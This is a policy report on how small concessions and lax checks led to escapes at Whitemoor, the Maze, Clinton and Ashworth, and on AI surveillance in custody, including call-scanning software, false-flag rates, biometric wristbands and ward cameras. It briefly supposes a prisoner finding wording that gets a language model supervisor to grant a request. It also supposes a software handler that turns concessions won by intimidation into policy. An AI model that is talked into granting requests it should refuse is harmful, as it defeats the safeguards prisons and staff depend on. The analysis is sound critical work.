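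People in authority had some warning. The Chief Inspector of Prisons had visited the unit and been fairly uncritical of it. *Staff at Semtex prison knew of security failings* (Mills, 1994) reports that senior staff knew a month before the escape that someone had smuggled in three cameras. Woodcock also criticised the Prison Service for failing to learn from an armed escape at Brixton in 1991.

The government accepted all 64 of Woodcock's recommendations. A separate disciplinary investigation found serious shortcomings but recommended no charges against staff (Hansard, 1995). By December 1995 another reviewer, General Sir John Learmont, had found a "sea change for the better" at Whitemoor (Hansard, 1995). Six months later, the Prison Service asked Sir Donald Acheson to examine whether the regime in its special secure units was affecting prisoners' health. His report led the service to review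 each prisoner's health every three months (Hansard, 1997).

### A party for prisoners' children

The Maze had gone 14 years without another escape when a prisoner got out during a Christmas party. Narey's *Report of an Inquiry into the Escape of a Prisoner* (1998) traces how the party changed over three years. Narey formally interviewed 36 officers, watched another Christmas party and met the leaders of the prisoner factions.

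In the summer of 1994 the prison began holding parties twice a year in the gymnasium for prisoners' children, with Quakers and other volunteers looking after them. In 1996 the prisoners of one loyalist group refused to attend unless their partners could come too, and the prison agreed. Prisoners also won permission to stay behind and clear up after their families had gone, arguing that it was inhumane for children to see their fathers loaded into vans and driven back to the cells.

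Each step had a decent reason, but together they meant that the visitors left before anyone had counted the prisoners back in. On 10 December 1997, 47 women and 103 children came to a party, and Narey concluded that a prisoner, Liam Averill, left with them on the first bus. The last vehicle left 53 minutes later, so even if the final count had shown an extra adult, Averill would already have been outside.

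The prison had four counts between the gymnasium and the road. But each officer already knew how many people to expect, so some confirmed the number without counting. Extra counts add little if everybody repeats the first number. Narey recommended fewer counts, by officers who don't know the earlier results.

Narey blamed sloppy procedures and was not "in any way critical" of the principle of the parties. He thought the sloppiness came partly from a mistaken belief among staff that the factions had tacitly agreed not to abuse the privilege. He also thought easier family contact, including the parties, had reduced prisoners' sense of grievance and must have helped bring about and sustain the paramilitary ceasefires.

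The prison kept the parties and still let partners attend, but tightened its procedures. Staff photographed family groups on arrival, though Narey saw them struggle to use the photographs and advised dropping the idea. They also let no more than six prisoners at a time into the central area of the IRA blocks. Most importantly, officers took the prisoners back and counted them before any visitor could leave. Children might now see their fathers go, which is a real loss, but much smaller than having no party.

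### Favours and missed counts at Clinton

In June 2015 two convicted murderers, David Sweat and Richard Matt, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. Police killed Matt and captured Sweat after a search of about three weeks. Catherine Leahy Scott, the state's Inspector General, investigated the escape for a year. Her office questioned more than 170 witnesses and reviewed tens of thousands of pages, according to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* (2016).

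Both men had cultivated members of staff. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who worked in the prison's tailor shop, had relationships with them and smuggled in tools. *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break* (Lake Oconee Breeze, 2016) describes how a veteran officer had accepted paintings from a prisoner in exchange for favours. Scott called Mitchell's conduct willful and criminal, and the officer's actions reckless (quoted in WTSP, 2016). State officials had documented allegations about Mitchell and Sweat before the escape, but did not act on them.

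The favours worked because other staff had stopped checking. Officers at the front gate didn't search employees' bags. Sweat spent about 85 nights out of his cell, and staff should have made more than 400 checks during that time. Scott found that one proper check would have ended the escape, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016).

That figure suggests that the officers on Sweat's unit had more or less given up checking at night. If they had done even one check in a hundred properly, at random, the chance of missing him 400 times in a row would have been 0.99^400, or about 2 percent. Prison Legal News quotes Scott as calling the lapses "longstanding".

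Poor supervision endangers prisoners as well. Jack Beck of the Correctional Association of New York, which monitors the state's prisons, told WAMC that the failings behind the escape were also leading to staff abuse of prisoners.

Scott's office published a second report in August 2018. It found that another woman in the tailor shop had begun a relationship with a prisoner in 2017 and had brought him beef jerky, candy and cash. This time an officer noticed that she was acting strangely, and police arrested her. Surprise inspections at four prisons also found officers sleeping on duty, and two of the prisons, including Clinton, had blankets, mattresses, alarm clocks and a hammock. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) adds that the state had by then installed new cameras and metal detectors and made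 cell inspections more thorough, but this had evidently not stopped officers from sleeping on duty.

### Permissions that outlived their ban at Ashworth

The inquiry into Ashworth, a high secure hospital in Merseyside, describes what happened when staff granted permissions and nobody could take them back.

In September 1996 Steven Daggett, a patient in the hospital's Personality Disorder Unit, absconded during an escorted trip. After he returned, he wrote allegations about his ward, and the government set up a committee under a retired judge, Peter Fallon. Fallon, Bluglass and colleagues (1999), in *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into the Personality Disorder Unit*, found his description largely accurate. Patients were running their own businesses, staff ignored hospital policies, and security was "grossly inadequate".

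Their timetable shows that in September 1993 the team on Daggett's ward agreed that several patients, including him, could manage their own money. In March 1995 the security department banned patients from handling cash cards and credit cards, and the head of the hospital banned them from trading. Managers confirmed the card ban in July. In August one of them drafted a policy on the cards, and in October a doctor wrote in with the patients' views. In April 1996 another manager wrote that the answer was "definitely no". The cards were still on the ward on 30 May, nearly 15 months after the ban, when a manager went there and insisted that staff destroy them. The ward shop closed in June.

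The most serious harm came through visiting. Staff let a child spend time on the ward, often unsupervised, with men with appalling criminal records, and the committee concluded that she was being groomed for abuse. This was a failure of containment, although it happened inside the hospital. Some clinical staff had judged the contact to be in the patient's interests and gave far too little weight to the child's welfare.

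Fallon and colleagues also found that managers had suppressed four critical internal reports and that ministers had twice been misled. They recommended closing the hospital. The government kept it open and asked Sir Richard Tilt, a former head of the Prison Service, to review security at all three high secure hospitals in England. In 2000 he called for stronger perimeters and tighter procedures inside. But Ashworth's history also suggests that strictness does not solve every problem. An earlier inquiry there, which reported in 1992, had investigated complaints that staff were ill-treating patients.

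### Accommodations, negligence and corruption

| Case | Concession | Purpose | Check it weakened | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 1983 | Orderly jobs with free movement | Work, and a clean block | Escorts and close supervision | 14 years without an escape |
| Whitemoor, 1994 | Covered windows | Privacy | Officers' view of shared rooms | "Sea change for the better" by 1995 |
| Whitemoor, 1994 | No compulsory rub-down searches of visitors | Visitors' dignity | Searches on arrival | Prison restored the searches |
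| Whitemoor, 1994 | Food deliveries | Morale | Control of goods coming in | Woodcock recommended a separate building for inspecting deliveries |
| Whitemoor, 1994 | Large amounts of stored property | Comfort | Complete searches of belongings | Limits on possessions in high security prisons |
| Maze, 1997 | Partners at parties, and prisoners staying to clear up | Family ties, and sparing children distress | Counting prisoners before visitors left | Parties continued, with the count first |
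| Clinton, 2015 | Favours between staff and prisoners | No legitimate one | Staff's independence from prisoners | Another relationship in 2017 |
| Ashworth, 1993–96 | Patients managing their own money | Probably independence | Hospital's control of money | Banned in March 1995, ended in May 1996 |

Most of these are accommodations, in which somebody wanted something for an understandable reason and staff agreed to it or tolerated it. The favours at Clinton were corruption, because the employees got something for themselves. Much of what went wrong is missing from the table because it was negligence that no prisoner had asked for, such as gate officers waving the kitchen lorry through and night staff at Clinton failing to count prisoners.

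The distinction matters because refusing more requests only helps with accommodations. If Clinton had refused every legitimate request Matt and Sweat made, its officers would still have failed to notice Sweat's absence for 85 nights. Whitemoor and the Maze party best support the idea that small concessions accumulate and lead to an escape. Clinton provides almost no support for it, and Hennessy's evidence is mixed.

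Some cases, such as the shopping trips at Whitemoor, are hard to classify as concessions. The trips started as a way to keep up morale, but an officer who drives 25 miles for a prisoner he fears isn't really granting a concession.

Staff could often have replaced the lost check without refusing the request. The Maze did this when it moved the count, and Whitemoor could have offered visitors who disliked being touched another effective search. The hobbies room is a harder case, because any camera or officer that restored the staff's view would also have taken away the privacy. Nobody at Whitemoor seems to have deliberately chosen between the two.

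### Why an inquiry can't measure the risk

Governments order inquiries after disasters, so investigators rarely study the prisons where the same concession did no harm. In an invented example, staff in 900 of 1,000 secure units let prisoners cover a window, and 1 percent of units have an escape whether or not they allow this. Nine escapes would then be from units that allow it and one from a unit that doesn't, so nine of the ten inquiries would report covered windows even though these had no effect on the escape rate.

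None of these inquiries counted the units that had curtains and stayed secure, so they cannot show whether curtains matter. Narey comes closest, mentioning in passing that the Maze had been holding its parties for more than three years when Averill escaped from one, and that every prisoner released on parole that Christmas came back. Courthouse News reports that the Clinton escape was the first in the prison's 150-year history. Even serious negligence, then, can go on for a long time without an escape. This does not excuse it, since one escape can cost lives, but it means nobody can work out the risk of a concession from these reports.

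Hindsight is also a problem. Woodcock wrote that the escape could have happened on any day of the week with the same chance of success. Yet the Chief Inspector of Prisons had seen the unit before the escape without raising much alarm. Perhaps his inspection was too lenient, or perhaps the curtains seemed scandalous only after six men had escaped. Hennessy tried to correct for hindsight, but nobody can do so completely.

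Hennessy couldn't establish how guns got into the Maze, and Woodcock couldn't establish how they got into Whitemoor. The suspension of searches at Whitemoor is a plausible explanation, but Woodcock said only that it was possible. If the guns came in another way, the most notorious concession in his report may have contributed nothing directly to the escape.

Staff witnesses may exaggerate how much prisoners manipulated them, because conditioning gives them an excuse for lapses that would otherwise look like laziness. At Clinton, some staff refused to cooperate even with immunity from prosecution.

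Inquiries are much better at establishing how a particular check stopped working and whether it would have caught the escape. Narey's account of officers who knew the answer before they counted is convincing without any statistics, and a prison can act on it straight away.

### Which of these failures software would share

Software would be at least as likely as people to leave exceptions in place. If it grants a permission with no end date, that permission will continue until somebody intervenes. Software could easily attach an end date to every permission, and at Ashworth it could have blocked a cancelled cash card on the day of the ban. But somebody has to decide that permissions should expire, and at Ashworth the trouble was getting anyone to carry out the decision.

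A handler could make drift worse. Suppose Whitemoor had built one in 1993 and used its officers' past decisions to decide what was acceptable. Because officers had already allowed a sheet over one window and blinds on another, the handler would have approved the net curtains. It would have treated concessions won by intimidation as prison policy, and applied them more consistently than the officers did.

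Using the rulebook instead wouldn't entirely solve this. At the Maze in 1997, officers were still instructed to patrol the visiting rooms. Prisoners had threatened officers who tried, so the officers withdrew first to the ends of the rooms and then to observation cubicles. The governors knew this. Software working from the written instructions would have approved visits as if officers were walking between the tables.

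Software could also repeat the counting error. If a system displays "52 expected" before an officer counts, he is likely to count 52. Narey's remedy also works here and costs nothing. The screen should not show the expected number until the officer has entered his own.

Fear is different, because an AI supervisor has no family for prisoners to threaten. Its refusal might also protect an officer, who could truthfully say that the decision wasn't his. But prisoners would soon find out who can override the system, and they could threaten that person at home. At Whitemoor, it was officials and a minister, not officers on the wing, who left searches suspended for 17 months, and an AI supervisor would have followed their decision.

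Software also could not have been corrupted with paintings or love letters the way the staff at Clinton were. A prisoner might still find wording that gets a language model to grant a request, and only experiments can show how often that works.

Software's clearest advantage is that it doesn't get bored. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *The Future of the Special Secure Units* quotes an officer who, before Woodcock reported, called the job "an ocean of boredom" with occasional moments of terror. A sensor would have checked Sweat's bed the same way on the eighty-fifth night as on the first. Somebody would still have had to respond to the alert, and in 2017 some of the officers who would have received an alert were asleep.

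The same commentary argues that staff usually hear about escape plans from another prisoner who doesn't want trouble, and that a prison could lose this source. On an ordinary wing, that prisoner can go to the office for a newspaper or a form and quietly mention which cell to search. The Whitemoor unit was so small and closed that no one could do this unseen, and in H7 at the Maze the prisoners were too united for anyone to want to. If a tablet handles the newspapers and forms, prisoners on ordinary wings will have fewer reasons to go to the office, and anyone who still goes will be more conspicuous.

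## AI that listens to calls and reads messages

Prison staff often hear about escape plans from other prisoners. Companies now sell software that searches phone calls and messages for such plans. The jail in Suffolk County, New York, scanned as many as 600,000 minutes of calls a month, according to Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski. More than 60 officers would have to work full time to listen to those 10,000 hours of calls.

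The jail used Verus, a monitoring system from LEO Technologies, a Texas company also known as LeoTech. If such a system works, staff can more easily agree to an extra call or a more private place to make it, because they can still find out what the caller said. Whether it works depends on how many of its flags are right and what staff do with them.

### From the recording to the flag

The system records a call, identifies the speakers, transcribes what they say and searches the transcript before it raises a flag. A staff member then reviews the flag and decides whether to act. Suppose the man with the Sunday video call also phones his wife on Wednesdays, and one week he says, "Ask my brother to be at the gate at four on Friday," meaning the gate of his daughter's school.

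The centre's phone company records the call, and Verus collects the recording automatically. According to LEO Technologies' *Verus AI*, the product works with several phone companies' systems, so an agency can add it without changing phone companies. Errors can start at this stage, because the phone company may record a call that should be private, such as one to a lawyer, and it can't record what the man says in the yard or on a smuggled phone.

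The next step is to identify the speaker. Phone systems normally attribute a call to the owner of the PIN, a personal code entered before the call. But prisoners lend, sell and steal PINs, so the remark about the gate could be added to another man's record. In July 2026 LEO Technologies launched Verus Voice AI, which builds a profile of each voice over many calls. It alerts investigators when a voice doesn't seem to match the PIN, according to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*.

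Voice matching can also identify the wrong person, and the risk grows with the number of voices on file. If an investigator compares one voice with 200,000 stored profiles, and the software wrongly matches one profile in every 10,000, the search will return about 20 false matches and at most one correct match.

Verus then turns the recording into text with Amazon Transcribe and translates it if necessary. If the transcript has "date" where the man said "gate", a search for gates will miss the call. The opposite mistake could make an innocent call look suspicious. Transcription software also sometimes invents whole phrases. Pullen (2025) cites a study of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription tool, in which this happened about 1 percent of the time. In 38 percent of those cases the invented words were harmful, for example because they added violence. She calculates that if each of the nearly 2 million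 people locked up in the United States made one call, 20,000 of the transcripts would contain invented phrases. On the same figures, about 7,600 would contain harmful ones.

This is only a rough guide, because Verus uses a different tool. LEO Technologies promises accurate text "across languages and dialects", but its product page gives no error rates. An agency needs a separate rate for each language and dialect its prisoners speak, because an average of 2 percent could hide a rate of 1 percent in English and 15 percent in a language that only a few prisoners speak.

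Noise probably also makes transcripts less accurate. The man takes his Sunday call beside a television, which makes the call harder for him too. If he moved to the interview room, an officer could no longer overhear him, but the software could probably transcribe the call better.

The simplest way to search the text is with a list of words. LEO Technologies has placed investigators inside client agencies to add local slang to the list, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *US prisons and jails using AI to mass-monitor millions of inmate calls*. A list that includes "gate" would flag a call about picking up a child at the school gate but miss a plan to meet "out front". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) quotes a patent from GTL, a prison phone company, in which the word "blow" suggests drug dealing. A search for that word could flag a man for drugs because he told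 his sister that their father's death was a terrible blow.

Language models can use context, so a model might notice that a man in custody had just been talking about his daughter's homework. It might also mistake an ordinary conversation for a coded one. People who use a code try to sound ordinary, so no method can catch every coded conversation without also flagging some ordinary ones.

Securus, one of the largest prison phone companies, has trained a language model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. It has also piloted its AI tools on live conversations, as MIT Technology Review reported in December 2025. Scripps News reports that the company could build models for particular states or counties, which might help with local slang. Securus's president, Kevin Elder, said the tool can spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated".

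That is a much vaguer target than an escape plan. A man who says he could kill his cellmate is usually complaining about something minor, such as snoring. If he then does nothing, the company could say that he never meant it, or that he thought about it and changed his mind. Errors are hard to measure because nobody can say what a correct flag would have been.

### Why most flags are false

Even accurate software raises mostly false flags when it looks for something rare. In an invented example, people in custody make a million calls, and 100 of them contain a serious threat or a plan to escape. The software catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It therefore raises 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right.

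The software is still useful for choosing which calls to hear. About one in 112 flagged calls would matter, compared with one in 10,000 calls chosen at random. But an officer who treated a flag as evidence would be wrong more than 99 percent of the time.

Catching more of the dangerous calls barely changes this. If the software caught all 100, about 1 percent of its flags would be right. Reducing the false flags helps far more:

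| Harmless calls wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The base rate, or how common the behavior is among all calls, matters just as much. Suppose callers use someone else's PIN in 5 percent of the million calls, and the software is as accurate as before. It raises 45,000 true flags and 9,500 false ones, so 83 percent are right. A vendor whose flags mostly concern borrowed PINs could truthfully report that most of its flags were correct, even if nearly all of its flags about escapes were false. Any agency that asks for an accuracy figure should ask for a separate one for each kind of flag.

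### What a human reviewer adds

LEO Technologies says that investigators make every decision and that the software only gives them leads. But The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call* points out that the company has also advertised its voice search as a way to eliminate manual verification. Agencies that buy the product for that reason may not have enough staff to review the leads and make every decision themselves.

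If each review takes ten minutes, the 10,089 flags in the example will take about 1,680 hours, or roughly a year of one officer's time. An officer who reviews 20 flags a day will hear a call that matters about once every six working days. The other calls will be about everyday matters like school pickups and money, and reviewing them will be boring. At Clinton prison, bored or careless officers stopped checking whether prisoners were in their beds.

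Even a careful reviewer leaves many errors uncorrected. Suppose he upholds 90 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones. He will pass on 81 calls that matter and 500 that don't, so 86 percent of the people who face some consequence will have done nothing wrong.

Reporters from The Appeal watched a sergeant at a jail in Fort Bend County, Texas, review calls flagged by Investigator Pro, a Securus voice-matching tool. The tool scored its best match at 83 percent and its worst at 45 percent. The sergeant conceded that a defence lawyer might dispute such evidence, but still passed the recordings to prosecutors.

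He may have expected the prosecutors to judge the recordings, while they may have assumed that he already had. Repeated headcounts at the Maze Christmas party failed for much the same reason.

The remedy proposed there, checking without knowing the expected answer, would also work here. A reviewer could listen to the call and write down what he thinks it means before seeing why the software flagged it. Managers could also slip in old calls whose meaning they already know, to see how often reviewers get them right.

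Verus can summarise calls and write parts of the investigator's report. A reviewer who reads only the summary is checking the software's conclusion against the software's own account of the evidence, so he also needs the recording. If he doesn't speak the language of the call, he needs an interpreter too, because the translation may be wrong.

An officer who plays back the minute before the remark about the gate will hear about the daughter's school and close the flag. If he doesn't play it back, the centre may search the man's room, stop his calls or move him to stricter housing. The man's brother may also come under suspicion. An add-on called Verus ID uses CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database, to look up the person who receives a call.

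### Calls to lawyers

The best-documented errors happen at the first step, when a phone company records calls between prisoners and their lawyers. People in several states have sued the phone company Securus over this in recent years. The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* (2025) reports that Securus has settled some of the cases and denies recording protected calls on purpose. Defence lawyers found some of the recordings in documents that prosecutors had handed over. In New York City, audits found more than 1,500 wrongly recorded calls between people in jail and their legal advisers, according to press coverage cited by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project.

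ICE says it gives people in immigration detention free, unmonitored and unrecorded calls to listed legal and pro bono organisations. But a lawyer told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2023) that the Bluebonnet Detention Facility in Texas had recorded every phone call with his client. The facility had no confidential line for legal calls.

At a centre in Farmville, Virginia, a detainee with post-traumatic stress disorder had to phone his lawyers from the dormitory. He couldn't talk about childhood sexual trauma or threats from gangs with other men listening, although his case depended on both. He needed a private room to make his case, though it may look like a small comfort on a request form.

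TRULEO, a rival of LEO Technologies, advertises software that identifies lawyers' calls and leaves them out of its analysis. If the software checks a list of phone numbers, it will miss a lawyer who calls from a new mobile number. If it relies on what the callers say, it has to process part of a private conversation before it can identify it as private. Software that sorts detainees' messages into critical and noncritical ones has the same problem.

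A separate channel for lawyers avoids much of this. In its 2027 budget request, the Department of Justice asked for $46.0 million for federal prisons to have mail scanned off site and to provide e-mail between prisoners and their lawyers. The channel still depends on staff registering each lawyer promptly, but they can do that before anyone says anything confidential.

### How the systems spread and changed purpose

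LEO Technologies began marketing Verus in 2017. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *U.S. prisoner surveillance tech faces crackdown calls* (2022) reports that Verus had scanned close to 300 million minutes of calls by February 2022. The company's latest figure is 4.2 billion minutes, and more than 250 facilities use Verus. Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract* reports that the bureau, which runs 120 institutions, gave the company a five-year contract worth over $106 million in May 2026. Ohio's legislature has budgeted $1 million for software to transcribe and analyse every call from the state's prisons. Securus and GTL now include AI monitoring in their phone services by default, so a jail may get it without seeking it.

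The uses have also grown. Suffolk County's sheriff asked the federal government for $700,000 and called Verus a key tool against gangs and violent crime, but the jail later scanned calls for a much wider range of subjects. During the pandemic, at least three states searched calls for mentions of coronavirus. Nobody had bought the system for that purpose, but it might have helped sick prisoners get a doctor.

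In an earlier reply to critics, LEO Technologies said that Verus was not voice recognition software and dealt only with the words of a call, "not the caller's identity". The company now sells a product that identifies callers by voice, "even when they don't want to be identified". An agency that agreed to Verus may have years of recordings that the new product can search. Institutions can gain new powers from an old permission, much as a prisoner would in a capability leak.

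ICE's plans also rely on old recordings. Its undated *FALCON Phone Data Analysis Guide* already shows staff how to find all of a detainee's calls and rank his most frequent contacts. Manríquez reports that the suite ICE asked vendors about in October 2026 would turn millions of archived calls into voice profiles of detainees and the people they phoned.

ICE hasn't bought or deployed the suite, and in its 133 answers to vendors' questions it didn't settle how long it would keep the profiles. That's reasonable this early, but a contract would have to set a retention period, or the profiles may stay on file. It would also have to specify who must check a voice match before anyone acts on it. In Fort Bend County, the jail took a voiceprint from everyone admitted, including people awaiting trial, and kept it after release unless it received an expunction order.

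Relatives have even less say. New York's prison system has analysed the voices of people outside prison to find those who regularly speak to several prisoners, according to *Prisons Across the United States Are Quietly Building Databases*, a news investigation copied on the blog Stare Into the Lights My Pretties. Such a search could find someone who passes messages for a gang, but it would also find a chaplain or a mother with two sons in prison.

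The Ministry of Justice's tool for seized phones in England avoids some of these errors. Its trial covered more than eight million messages, or about 250 per phone (Dunton, 2025, *'AI for all'*). The messages are already text, so transcription errors don't arise, but several men may have shared a phone, and no PIN identifies who sent each message. Flags are probably right more often than on ordinary calls, because prisoners aren't allowed these phones and the ministry says gangs and drug dealers often use them. Many of the messages will still be to girlfriends and mothers, and the number of messages read doesn't show how many flags were correct.

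### Claimed successes and who pays for them

The vendors' best stories concern serious crimes. In one, a prisoner allegedly threatened on the phone to kill the judge and the prosecutor in his case. LEO Technologies' *Verus Featured in Sheriff & Deputy Magazine* (2022) describes another, in which Suffolk County's sheriff said that monitoring calls had helped to break a murder case involving the MS-13 gang, in which four teenagers died. The calls were between a suspect and her boyfriend, an MS-13 member in the county jail. Investigators who had those two names could have listened to those calls, so the case is better evidence for monitoring suspects than for scanning everyone.

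LEO Technologies also reports that Georgia's prison system now completes tasks that once took "days upon days" in a fraction of the time, and that Idaho's can now link prisoners to accomplices outside before crimes occur. The time savings are easy to believe, since software can process calls and messages faster than people can, but prevention is much harder to establish because it requires evidence that the crimes would otherwise have happened.

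Customers aren't always independent sources either. Steven Harpe promoted AI while he ran Oklahoma's prison system and is now LEO Technologies' chief product officer. He may well be right about what the software did for Oklahoma, but an agency considering a purchase should look for evidence from someone with no stake in the sale.

Pullen wants researchers to measure the accuracy of LEO Technologies' and Securus's tools. A useful test would have trained listeners judge a random sample of calls without seeing which ones the software flagged, then compare their judgments with the software's. With only 100 calls that matter in a million, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one, so the researchers would also need to plant some staged calls.

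Critics also object to how companies obtain the data. According to Prison Phone Justice, prisoners hear that the phone company is recording their calls, but they probably don't know that it may train an AI model on the recordings. They can't easily object, because the phone is often their only way to reach their families. One prisoner had to help train a system to recognise his voice or lose access to the phone. He described the voiceprint as "another part of myself that I had to give away".

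Callers may also pay for the surveillance. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which limits what American prison phone companies can charge, barred them from passing most of the cost of surveillance on to callers. In October 2025 it reversed this and voted for higher price caps that let companies recover the cost of recording and analysing calls, including with AI. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prison rights group Worth Rises, objects that Securus doesn't pay prisoners for their data and is "actually charging them while collecting their data". Permission for a longer call doesn't help a prisoner who can't afford the extra minutes.

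### What a monitored call lets staff allow

Monitoring lets staff check a call they have allowed as an accommodation. If the detainee takes his Sunday call in the interview room, the recording replaces the officer who used to overhear him in the dayroom. But the recording doesn't show whether someone is standing behind him telling him what to say, or whether he is crying when the call ends. The centre could let him use the room, keep recording his calls, and have an officer look in through the window now and then.

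The check works only if someone reviews the flags in time. In a centre with a six-week backlog, a man could arrange an escape by phone and be gone before anyone played the recording. Meanwhile, staff would keep approving requests because "the calls are monitored". The Maze prison made a similar mistake in 1983, when it allowed more visits without searching prisoners properly afterwards.

At the error rate in the example, 10,000 extra calls would produce about 100 false flags, which would take 17 hours to review. A centre can plan for that, so it's a poor reason to refuse calls. Extra calls may not lead to more misuse either. The call provider Ameelio told Vermont legislators that misuse of communications had fallen sharply with its service (Feng, 2026).

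Once staff dismiss a false flag, they also have to remove it from the person's record. If 1 percent of harmless calls are wrongly flagged, a man who makes two a day will get about seven false flags a year, while one who calls once a week will probably get none or one. The Bureau of Prisons has asked vendors for tools that include risk-based scoring. If such a score counted dismissed flags, men who phoned their families often would look more dangerous, and staff might refuse them the interview room because of it.

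## AI that watches cells and scores risk

Some jails and hospitals now use wristbands and cameras to alert staff when someone collapses in his room. These sensors can also make it easier to grant an accommodation such as uninterrupted sleep, because staff may not need to open a man's door and wake him to know that he is breathing. Other software estimates how likely a prisoner is to be violent, and prisons use this score to help decide how freely he can move and what work he can do. A wrong score can change many of his permissions for months, while a sensor's mistake usually concerns one person on one night.

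### Wristbands in American jails

4Sight Labs makes OverWatch, a wristband that measures heart rate, blood oxygen, skin temperature, stress and sleep, according to Allegheny County's *ACJ Partners with 4Sight Labs to Provide OverWatch Technology* (2026). The county's jail in Pittsburgh began using it in July 2026 for people who are withdrawing from drugs, on suicide watch or otherwise medically vulnerable.

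In Ashland County, Ohio, the wristband alerts nurses and officers if someone's heart rate spikes or oxygen level dips, according to WYSU's *Why jail officials believe a biometric bracelet could save lives* (2026). The sheriff's office in Flagler County, Florida, treats a spike as a possible sign of withdrawal or an overdose, and a drop as a possible cardiac event, WLOV reports. But a heart also speeds up during a nightmare or an argument, so someone has to check on the person.

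In Philadelphia, people wear a biometric wristband for their first five days in jail. KUAF's *Can a biometric bracelet keep people from dying in jail?* (2025) describes a nurse there trying to set off an alarm for a reporter. She banged a wristband against her hand and then against the wall, but nothing happened. Meanwhile, another wristband in the building raised a false alarm because its wearer had rolled over on it.

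The company's chief executive, David Sanders, said someone had tested the first wristband the same way earlier that day. Staff had cleared the alert, and the device had learned to ignore that kind of movement. Learning from cleared alerts should reduce false alarms, but it could also hide real emergencies. If staff clear several alerts caused by the restless sleep of a prisoner with epilepsy, the wristband might ignore his next seizure. A prisoner might also be able to condition the device, much as prisoners condition officers, by knocking it against his bed for a few nights.

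The wristbands have helped some people. Philadelphia's jails credit them with catching two life-threatening emergencies in the first few months, including a woman's serious neck infection. In Ashland, a man going through alcohol withdrawal was taken to intensive care after an alert about his low heart rate. The nurse said staff would have found him without the alert, but a little later.

Allegheny County calls OverWatch "a proven success", with more than 174 verified life-saving interventions among more than 50,000 wearers. The jails that use the product reported these cases, and the county offers no comparison with similar jails that don't use it. Some of the 174 may therefore be people whom staff would have found anyway, like the man in Ashland. The seller, 4Sight Labs, is more cautious and says that it can't guarantee any safety outcome and that its products aren't medical devices for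 diagnosis.

The wearers had spent over 4 million hours in the wristbands, with one intervention for every 23,000 hours. If each wristband raised one false alarm every 100 hours, staff would answer about 230 false alarms for each alarm that saved a life. As with flagged phone calls, most alerts would be wrong because emergencies are rare. But a false alarm here means only a short walk for a nurse, and nobody is punished for it, so a jail can reasonably accept many more false alarms from wristbands than from phone calls.

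EPIC, an American privacy organisation, points out that the places buying these devices are often the most understaffed, and that an alert is useless if nobody can respond. The equipment can also fail. Albuquerque's jail cancelled its contract because the wristbands had a two-hour battery life and didn't work with its network. The company said the jail had an older version.

People in Philadelphia can opt out, but one wearer, Erikson Barrios, didn't feel he had a choice. "It's jail," he said. "You got control over nothing." Another, George Beckett, has a seizure disorder and was glad that someone would come and check on him, even though the band disturbed his sleep. (Jail officials chose the interviewees and watched the interview with Beckett.)

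Ashland is stricter. If a nurse decides that someone has a health risk, that person must wear the wristband or stay in certain parts of the jail. The jail introduced the wristband to prevent deaths, but these prisoners now need it to move around freely. The data may also be put to new uses, as recordings of prisoners' phone calls were. Rules on consent, storage and reuse vary from place to place, according to *U.S. jails expand continuous biometric monitoring as data rules lag* (Kimery, 2026).

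### Cameras that look for emergencies

A jail can also run software on the video it already collects. Rockwall County, Texas, uses a 4Sight Labs product called OptiGuard with its existing cameras. Harris County, also in Texas, has only asked vendors what they could offer. Its officials want cameras that detect threats and medical emergencies as they happen. The software would have to infer both from people's appearance and movement, and it might not be able to tell whether a man lying still on his bunk is asleep or dying.

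Tracy Woodson-Smith, whose son died in the Harris County jail in 2023, told ABC News that AI might have shown the guards he was having an asthma attack. An alert might have helped him if a guard had been free to respond.

One vendor, Coram AI, says its cameras can also reconstruct where a prisoner has been during the day. That could make it safer to let him push a laundry trolley between wings, since staff could check his route afterwards. But they would learn about a detour only after he had made it, and the same cameras would follow visitors and lawyers.

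The Cook County sheriff in Chicago wants to use BriefCam, a video-analysis product, in the county jail. Officials took the proposal off a committee's agenda in May 2026 after objections. In October, the Coalition to End Money Bond said in *Community Groups Call on Commissioners to Stop AI Surveillance in Cook County Jail* (2026) that the sheriff was still pursuing the proposal, and that the campaigners knew of no jail or prison that had ever used BriefCam.

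Illinois requires staff to check in person on everyone in custody every 30 minutes. The coalition reports in *REJECT BRIEFCAM AI SURVEILLANCE IN COOK COUNTY JAIL* (2026) that an audit found Cook County wasn't meeting the standards for these checks nearly 20 percent of the time. It fears that cameras would replace the checks. Cameras could help most in a jail that misses checks, but a jail that misses them because it has too few officers will also have too few to answer the alerts.

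### Oxevision on psychiatric wards

Researchers have studied automated monitoring most closely on psychiatric wards in England, where several NHS trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals) use a system called Oxevision. An infrared-sensitive camera on the bedroom wall measures a patient's pulse and breathing rate without touching him. The system also tracks his movements and alerts staff based on where he is and what he is doing. Staff can watch up to 15 seconds of video when they take a reading or respond to an alert, but the video is blurred after an alert.

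Patients may wrongly conclude that nobody keeps video. According to NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, the manufacturer first conceded in October 2025 that the systems record. One London trust says staff can request recordings when they review an incident.

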